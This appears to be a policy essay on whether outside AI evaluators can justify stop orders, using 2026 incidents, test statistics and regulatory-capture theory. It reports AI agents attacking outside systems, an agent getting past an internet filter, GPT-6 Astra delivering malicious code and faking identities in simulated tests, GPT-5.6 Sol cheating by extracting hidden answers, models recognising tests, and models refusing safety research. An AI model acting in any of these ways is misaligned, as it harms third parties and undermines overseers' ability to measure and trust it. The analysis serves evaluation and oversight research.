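OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, but their work grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human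 researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results from the AI agents doing the analysis were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that their drafting and redaction choices were also influenced by the concern that developers might not invite outside evaluators after the next serious incident if they were too harsh.

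This is unusually candid, and it doesn't mean that METR hid anything important, but it shows how a company can influence a report without making a threat. A red team with the power to halt a system would face the same pressure over a much more expensive decision, unless the company had to let it back in.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the documents mean. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three such employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

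Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, said a manager told him he was being dismissed because of how he had communicated with it. According to his account in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), nobody told him what he had said wrong, and OpenAI put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

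Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss the details in public.

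The Free Press Journal, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had begun looking for a leak after a September news article about Astra's design, and that its security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing design details to Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, partly through disappearing messages. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak.

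Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act if the researchers passed on protected designs, but if they did only what their jobs required, it punished the cooperation that outside evaluation depends on. Either way, the remaining employees have reason to be careful around evaluators until they know what they may share. Korbak and colleagues made this point to OpenAI's oversight bodies, writing that conduct considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal.

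Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. Under the Apollo agreement, employees know more clearly who may talk to evaluators, but only because OpenAI now chooses those people. A written list of topics that any employee may discuss without being dismissed would have made the rules clear without narrowing the evaluators' sources so much.

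### Who stopped what in 2026

AI companies halted several systems in 2026, usually on their own initiative. OpenAI did so without an outside order when a model built for long tasks, which its employees were trying out, failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added closer monitoring.

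After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Outsiders had some influence, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But METR's report appeared on 26 August, more than a week after OpenAI had announced the pause. The large run began two days later, and OpenAI itself decided to proceed.

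OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. An agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. Outside pressure may have encouraged the pause, but OpenAI set the condition for ending it, saying it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

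The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal safety tests. This is the clearest example of a company refusing to release its own product because of a test result, and it weakens the claim that only an outsider would block a release. But OpenAI had just suffered several public incidents, so the decision doesn't show how it would respond to a similar result without public scrutiny.

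Anthropic's pauses followed incidents too. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. METR later began investigating the incidents, which could change what Anthropic does next, but METR had no part in ordering a pause that Anthropic had already announced.

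The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which lasted roughly 18 days, was different because the order came from outside the company. According to Fudan University, the US Department of Commerce gave the order, which covered only foreign users. TechRepublic reported a full shutdown. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from everyone else and so closed the models to everyone.

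Export control law is the most likely legal basis, judging by who gave the order and whom it covered. The Department of Commerce administers that law, which can restrict what foreign nationals receive even in the United States. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act was before Congress yet.

The department's order did not depend on a published finding by a red team. METR has since gained far more access to Anthropic than it had in June. If its six employees found a reason to halt a model today, they could publish it, but they would still have to persuade Anthropic or the government to act.

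## Whether red-team results can justify a stop order

If METR's six employees at Anthropic had the power to halt a model, they would have to decide which findings were strong enough to justify using it. A transcript of a model misbehaving shows that the model can fail under the conditions the testers set up. To justify a stop order, they would also need some estimate of how likely serious harm is in real use, and a reason to think that stopping this version would prevent it.

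A single successful attack can sometimes justify a stop order. If a red team gets working instructions for a biological weapon out of the version of a model that is on sale, other people can probably repeat the attack, so the testers don't need to know how often it works. But to assess a model's own tendencies, such as attacking systems outside its task, testers have to estimate from a sample how often the behaviour occurs.

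### False alarms and missed dangers

A test can flag a safe system or clear a dangerous one. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones. Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
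| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged system is dangerous is 35/130, or about 0.27. For a cleared system, it is 15/870, or about 0.017. The test classifies 89% of systems correctly, but nearly three-quarters of the systems it flags are safe, because safe systems outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of systems are dangerous. If only 1% were, a flagged system would be dangerous with probability 0.07. If 20% were, the probability would be 0.64. People who disagree about how many AI systems are dangerous can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to stop a system.

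A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both tests have the same error rates, a second positive result raises the probability of danger from 0.27 to 0.72, and a negative result lowers it to 0.11. Two teams that use the same scenarios will probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, and C the cost of stopping it. Letting the system run costs pL on average. Stopping it costs C whether or not it was dangerous and, in the simplest case, averts the whole loss. Stopping is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or in other words when

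p > C/L.

If stopping a system costs $100 million (C) and a harmful system left running causes $1 billion in losses (L), the threshold is 0.10. An evaluator who follows this rule would stop a flagged system in the example (0.27) and leave a cleared one running (0.017). Stopping all 130 flagged systems would cost $13 billion and avert $35 billion in losses, while the 15 missed systems would still cause $15 billion. The total cost would be $28 billion, compared with $50 billion if nobody stopped anything.

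Yet 95 of the 130 stopped systems would have been safe, so an authority can follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong in most of the cases where it acts. In this example, a judge who upheld an order only if the system was more likely than not to be dangerous would reject every halt based on a single flag.

If a stop averts only a fraction f of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(fL). For example, a stop might avert only 30% of the loss if thieves already have a copy of the weights or a rival is about to release a similar model. The threshold is then 0.33, and one flag no longer justifies a stop. A pause of a few days costs much less than a long stop, so one flag could more easily justify a pause while a second team tests the system.

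L, the loss from a catastrophe, is the hardest number to estimate. If it is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.001, and even a system that the red team cleared in the example exceeds it. With a possible loss that large, a test that misses 30% of dangerous systems can't show that a system is safe enough to run.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction r of runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would see no failures less than 5% of the time, so they can treat 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

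Sixty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%, and 3,000 clean runs with a rate of up to 0.1%. At 0.1%, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail on 1,000 of them. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower that limit to one failure in a million.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn less from repeating one scenario 60 times than from running 60 different ones, and neither approach teaches them much about situations they did not think of. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test's results apply much beyond its specific settings. But he thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat at tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

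A red team may also find no sabotage because the model refused the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. Those refusals provide little evidence of what the models would do if they accepted.

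### Three measurements of one model

Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably disclose it when asked. A model that cheats may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

In June 2026 METR encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated such runs:

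| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

If a law required a halt at 50 hours, whether Sol could keep running would depend only on the scoring method. METR's usual method makes sense for measuring ordinary programming ability, but a security evaluator would want to count the skill a model shows when it breaks into a test's hidden files.

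METR considered none of the three figures robust and instead relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It judged that Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment may well be right, but a court reviewing a stop order based on it would be assessing METR's expert opinion rather than a measurement.

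METR also found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected the problems and told METR about them, which suggested it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Such a model would look safer under a rule that only counts failures.

### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

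In September 2026, two tests of whether models stay within their authorised limits ranked OpenAI's models in opposite orders. In one, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their permitted targets. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hacking competition that AISI ran. The model had to break into a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so no real systems were at risk. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off.

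In 29% of runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the competition. Sol did so in 6% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer runs. In some runs Astra also created fake identities to deceive the project's maintainers. These rates may be too low, because some runs reached their limit before the model could finish an attack.

According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Both tests could be accurate, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse in a hacking task that has gone badly. The choice of scenarios could therefore determine which of the two models a stop authority halts.

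Small changes to the instructions also mattered. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, it carried out the most severe behaviour in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. If those 49 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be roughly 2% to 20%.

These results support trying narrower measures before a complete halt. An evaluator could require clear limits in the instructions, keep the cyber safeguards on and restrict the model's internet access. These measures are much less disruptive than withdrawing the model, although the four remaining attacks show that clear instructions alone are not enough. To justify stopping the whole product, the evaluator would also need to test Astra with its safeguards on.

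AISI based its scenarios on real incidents, including one of its own. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took some. The incident makes it harder to dismiss the later simulation as far-fetched. It also shows that a red team may need someone who can stop its own tests.

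### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified attacking by saying they were not. Souly and Fronsdal's team thinks these doubts may explain part of the result. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it sometimes claimed to find errors in the simulation that did not exist. In one run it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it counted only 63 characters.

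Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. Apollo Research found that Astra raised the possibility of a test more often than earlier models did. The AI news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour therefore did "not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. Evaluators cannot correct for this by adjusting every result in the same direction, because recognition may hide misbehaviour in one test and encourage it in another.

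Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its internal activity as well as in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, each detector scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

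The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which researchers trained a model to do so. They could then make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that mentioning a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. The mention of a test is therefore not enough reason for a company to dismiss a bad result or for an evaluator to dismiss a good one.

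A stop authority could at least measure how easily models recognise its tests as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures both how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easily models can detect a particular benchmark. A model's good behaviour is more convincing if it behaves equally well in scenarios it recognises as tests and scenarios it does not. Adjusting the model's internal activity during a test would provide stronger evidence, but this requires access to the model's internals.

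### What access, compute and time allow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can support. The paper describes the framework's cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What could still escape notice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
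| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangers that appear in standard tests, and glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled probing, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
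| 3: high | Years; full access to models and any company process | Most concealment and undisclosed large training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade verification | Several million dollars a year |

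Brundage and Dreksler's team considered only the first level achievable at the time. They thought the second could follow by mid-2026, the third would be very difficult, and the fourth was not yet feasible. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, less than the few weeks that even the first level usually takes. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

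A first-level audit can sometimes justify an emergency stop, because a working cyberattack is evidence of danger however limited the auditor's access was. But such an audit is weak grounds for approving a release when a mistake could be catastrophic.

An agent with a larger computing budget can make more attempts and reason for longer, so a model that fails under a small budget may succeed for a well-funded attacker. AISI (2026) reports that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. A model's failure in testing is reassuring only if the test budget resembles what real attackers could afford.

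The resource that helps an auditor most depends on what the audit is testing. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals when the auditor was estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different question. In that audit, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had.

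The third audit tested whether language models were lying. Without access to any internal layers, 3,000 examples gave a score of 0.90, where 1 means perfect separation of lies from honest replies. With access to one layer, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Access to deeper layers added little on average. More data can therefore make up for some of an auditor's missing access, but usually not all of it.

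The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the detectors for two models fell to around chance on one kind of lie. More training data often made this worse, probably because the detectors became too specialised. Goyal's team used benchmark lies and models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems. Even so, an evaluator should not order or lift a stop on the basis of a lie detector that has been shown to work only on the kinds of lies it was trained on.

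### Fixed triggers or an evaluator's judgement

A stop rule can either name a test result that automatically triggers a halt or leave the decision to the evaluator. With a fixed trigger, the company knows in advance which result would lead to a halt, and it has a harder time talking the evaluator out of acting. The evaluator also takes less of the blame, since it only has to report the result.

Crossing a fixed threshold triggers a stop only if the rule requires one. OpenAI's safety policy already uses fixed thresholds, and the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity after the model escaped a browser's protections, ran commands on the underlying computer and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards but not to stop, and it released the model to the public with restrictions.

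Even a fixed trigger can involve judgement. OpenAI was concerned about attacks on hardened systems, which have especially strong defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If the decision had depended on Irregular's tests alone, Astra might not have met the trigger. A trigger therefore has to specify the tests and targets as well as the ability it is meant to detect.

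A company can game a fixed trigger without falsifying anything. It can train the model on tasks that resemble the test, add a helpful sentence to the instructions, limit the computing budget or choose the most favourable way to score cheating. The model could also do badly on purpose if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. To make this harder, the evaluator can set the budget and scoring rules before seeing any results and keep some scenarios secret. Brundage and Dreksler's team recommends test environments that the company cannot observe, so that it can't prepare the model for them.

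An evaluator who wants a halt can also game a trigger by trying scenarios until one produces the required failure. AISI openly chose ten scenarios because they had produced the fault in Astra most often, which is a sensible way to study it. But a trigger based on a failure rate should also specify how the evaluator selects scenarios, or a determined evaluator could make almost any model fail.

Judgement works better than a fixed rule when results are unexpected. METR's time-horizon test gave no reliable number for Sol, so a fixed rule based on it would have been unusable, but METR could still consider other evidence. However, the company may control much of that evidence, as OpenAI did when it supplied the benchmark scores. A company can also offer an innocent explanation for each bad result, for instance that the model knew it was in a simulation.

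A biased evaluator can use uncertainty about whether a model recognises tests against the company. It might treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the model recognised the test, so that no result could count in the model's favour. Evaluators should therefore state beforehand what evidence would persuade them to lift a stop.

Combining the two approaches would limit both kinds of gaming. A fixed trigger could start a short pause, and an evaluator could then decide whether to extend it. The best triggers would be events that are hard to dispute, such as an attack on a real outside organisation or a company's refusal to allow an agreed test. Brundage and Dreksler's team says that auditors should draw negative conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason. Doing so would remove much of the benefit of hiding evidence.

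Test results also go out of date. A new tool, a different safety filter or further training can change what a system does, so Brundage and Dreksler's team wants an audit's conclusions to lapse after any material change. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new audit. A company might make many small updates, none large enough to require one, so an evaluator would need to compare the current system with the version it last tested, not just with the previous update.

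Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results were unreliable. Such a model would keep running if evaluators had to prove danger before stopping it, but not if the developer had to prove safety first.

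## How incentives lead an evaluator to stop or stay silent

An evaluator with strong evidence that a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to act on it. The evaluator may lose its next contract if it stops a client's model, and it faces no consequences for staying silent unless someone finds out. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly in how government regulators treat the industries they oversee.

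### How an industry acquires its regulator

The best-known account is economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules then operate mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase.

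Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use. An industry could ask for subsidies, but subsidies attract new firms, which take a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it. For example, the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern suggests that interest groups influenced the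 limits. However, good roads can bear heavier trucks, so a regulator that cared only about the public would also have set higher limits where the roads were good.

ProMarket (2021) explains why producers tend to win out over consumers. A small group with a lot at stake can organise, fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office. Consumers are numerous and each has little at stake, so they stay uninformed and unorganised. The frontier AI industry, with its handful of developers, fits this description well. On Stigler's theory, these companies would accept a stop authority most readily if it also kept out newcomers.

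Small firms can gain more from politics than their size would suggest. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The US proposals that exempt small AI developers may partly reflect the same political pressure, but there is also a safety argument for the exemptions, since small developers usually train less powerful models.

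Another ProMarket article lists five weaknesses in Stigler's paper, the first being that he overclaims. Stigler did accept that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurts the industry it covers, but he considered this exceptional. A power to halt an industry's main product would be such an exception. His theory is therefore a reason to watch what companies do to weaken the power after it exists, for instance when officials write the detailed triggers.

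### Collusion between the inspector and the inspected

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published 1986) models what happens once a supervisor is at work. The model has three parties: a principal who wants to know the truth, a supervisor who can observe it, and an agent who does the work. For AI, these would be the public, the evaluator and the company.

In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a sample of the pieces that a worker makes and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see all payments, he can pay the engineer a fixed salary. She then has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on her report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can agree on a clean report and share what the worker gains from it. In the extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire her.

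The reward is rarely money, because a bribe is evidence of collusion. Tirole observes that defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always claim to have hired them for their talent. The two sides need no explicit agreement if they expect to deal with each other again. Long relationships therefore make collusion easier, and he gives this as one reason organisations rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants.

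A company can reward an evaluator for leniency more easily than the public can reward one for honesty, because the company usually knows what the evaluator saw and whether it kept quiet, and the public doesn't. The company would keep this large advantage even if the public were willing to pay more.

Hidden rewards do no harm in the special case where the supervisor bears the whole financial result and is indifferent to risk, because she would then pay for every fault she concealed. This is the theoretical argument for letting an insurer hire the red team.

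A company might also reward an evaluator for not looking for problems. An evaluator that runs only easy tests can report truthfully that it found nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover this kind of collusion and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Thorough tests of a frontier model are expensive, so the public, which is the principal here, probably can't ignore it.

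### Future jobs, shared outlook and dependence on information

The movement of staff between regulators and industry, often called the revolving door, gives people a personal reason to be lenient. Even if an evaluator's employer could survive losing a client, the employee who led the tests might hope to work for that client next year. But people who have worked in an industry also know where its problems are. A former OpenAI engineer might look for a fault that others might not think to check for. Reiss (2012) argues that a close relationship with industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that whether it serves the public in a particular case is an empirical question.

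An evaluator may favour a company without expecting anything in return. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their workers against senior managers. He also cites Philip Selznick's idea that expertise creates a caste spirit. An AI evaluator with the same training and friends as the developers might likewise come to regard an alarming result as an ordinary engineering problem, and changing who pays the evaluator would not correct this.

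Evaluators also depend on companies for information. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that even their well-protected supervisor would need the laboratory's help to see and understand its systems. A company could exploit this by answering friendly evaluators within an hour and making critical ones wait a month. METR and Redwood Research admitted a related worry, that a harsh report on the Hugging Face breach might discourage companies from inviting evaluators again.

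### A model of the evaluator's decision

A small model shows how these pressures affect a stop authority. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose an evaluator can halt a client's system, which it believes is dangerous with probability p. Four other quantities matter:

- V is the value of the future work that the evaluator could lose.
- d is the probability that it loses this work if it orders a stop.
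- q is the probability that people find out if it stays silent about a real danger.
- R is what it then loses, for example through lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

Ordering a stop costs the evaluator dV on average, and staying silent costs it pqR. It therefore stops the system when

p > dV/(qR).

Suppose V is $20 million, R is $50 million and q is 0.3. If the client chooses and pays the evaluator, d might be 0.5. A stop then costs the evaluator $10 million on average, while silence about a danger that is certain to exist costs it $15 million on average, so the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67. If someone else assigns the evaluator and a pooled fund pays it, d might fall to 0.05, which would lower the threshold to 1/15, or 0.067.

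In the earlier example, where a stop cost $100 million and averted a loss of $1 billion, the best threshold for the public was 0.10. The client-paid evaluator's threshold is far above that, and the assigned evaluator's is slightly below it.

| Probability of danger | Best for the public | Client-paid evaluator | Assigned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Keep running | Stays silent | Stays silent |
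| 0.08 | Keep running | Stays silent | Stops needlessly |
| 0.27 (one failed test in the earlier example) | Stop | Stays silent | Stops |
| 0.72 (two independent failed tests) | Stop | Stops | Stops |

Both evaluators make mistakes, but the client-paid evaluator's can cost the public far more. The assigned evaluator's worst needless stop comes at a probability of about 0.067, when it spends $100 million to avert an expected loss of $67 million, a net loss to the public of $33 million. The client-paid evaluator's worst silence comes just below 0.67, when it saves the $100 million cost of a stop but leaves an expected loss of $667 million, a net loss of $567 million. In this example, dependence can therefore do about 17 times as much damage as excessive independence.

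If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the public's threshold falls to 0.001, and the assigned evaluator is also much too reluctant. An evaluator can lose only its own money and reputation, so R does not grow with the harm to everyone else. Independence alone therefore cannot make an evaluator care enough about the largest risks.

In the model, secrecy also protects a company. If q falls to 0.2, the client-paid evaluator's threshold reaches 1, so it would not order a stop even if it were certain of the danger. A company could bring this about without threatening anyone, by keeping anyone else from seeing the evidence.

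### Needless stops and rival paymasters

If d were zero, the evaluator would lose nothing by ordering a stop and would act on any suspicion at all. In this example a d of 0.075 would produce exactly the public's threshold, but it would be odd to protect the public by keeping evaluators slightly afraid of their clients. It would be better to make the evaluator pay something for a stop that proves unjustified. If the average penalty for a needless stop is F, the evaluator stops when

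p > (dV + F)/(qR + F).

For the assigned evaluator, a penalty of about $560,000 raises the threshold to 0.10. A penalty of $5 million raises it to 0.30, which is high enough that the evaluator would stay silent after one failed test. The penalty therefore has to be small, and it should not apply to decisions made in good faith.

Someone other than the client might reward the evaluator for stopping a system. If a rival company offers the evaluator future work, that offer offsets dV. If the offer is worth more than dV, the evaluator gains from a stop even when there is no danger. A government with political motives could distort the decision in the same way. Rules about who may pay the evaluator therefore have to cover the client's competitors as well as the client.

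### Why a single drastic power may go unused

The client may also keep misbehaving because the only available punishment is too severe to use. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes an "enforcement pyramid", in which the regulator uses mild sanctions often and severe ones rarely. The regulator cooperates at first, imposes harsher sanctions if a company breaks the rules, and returns to milder treatment when the company complies. The most severe sanction makes companies take the milder ones seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite expect an agency with a more severe final sanction to achieve better compliance and to need tough enforcement less often.

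Without the lower steps, a stop authority has no sensible response to a moderate fault. Suppose a fault would cause $50 million of damage and a halt would cost $100 million. The halt is not worth ordering even if the damage is certain, and the company knows this. An order to disable one feature might cost $2 million. If it would prevent the damage, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of damage exceeds 0.04.

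Mild orders are also less risky for the evaluator. A client is more likely to drop an evaluator that takes its main product off the market than one that restricts a single feature, so d is higher for the drastic order. An evaluator that can only order a complete halt or stay silent will tend to stay silent.

For AI, responses might escalate from a written question to a public warning, a compulsory safeguard, a ban on one use, a short pause and finally a complete halt.

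An overseer with a full range of escalating powers may still never use the strongest one. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but had not used the strongest when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA later said its powers needed strengthening. An evaluator could likewise spend years sending warnings, so it needs a deadline at each step to either escalate or explain in writing why it has not.

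*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) uses a repeated game to show that escalation works only if the company cares about future dealings. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns 3 in each period if it complies, 5 if it cheats while the regulator trusts it, and 1 while the two are in conflict. One condition for lasting cooperation is that the company values the next period at more than (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, times the present one. If cheating once earned 20 instead of 5, this threshold would rise to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89.

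A frontier AI company that believes one release will decide the race has little reason to fear a tougher inspection next year. Some harms would also occur before the evaluator reached the second step of the enforcement ladder. An evaluator therefore needs the right to start with a halt when harm is imminent.

### A seat for public-interest groups

The close relationship that lets a regulator and a company cooperate also makes collusion easier. *Tripartism* argues that the usual remedies, rotating staff, limiting their discretion or giving an agency several industries to oversee, make both capture and cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation, so that the regulator and the company no longer deal with each other alone.

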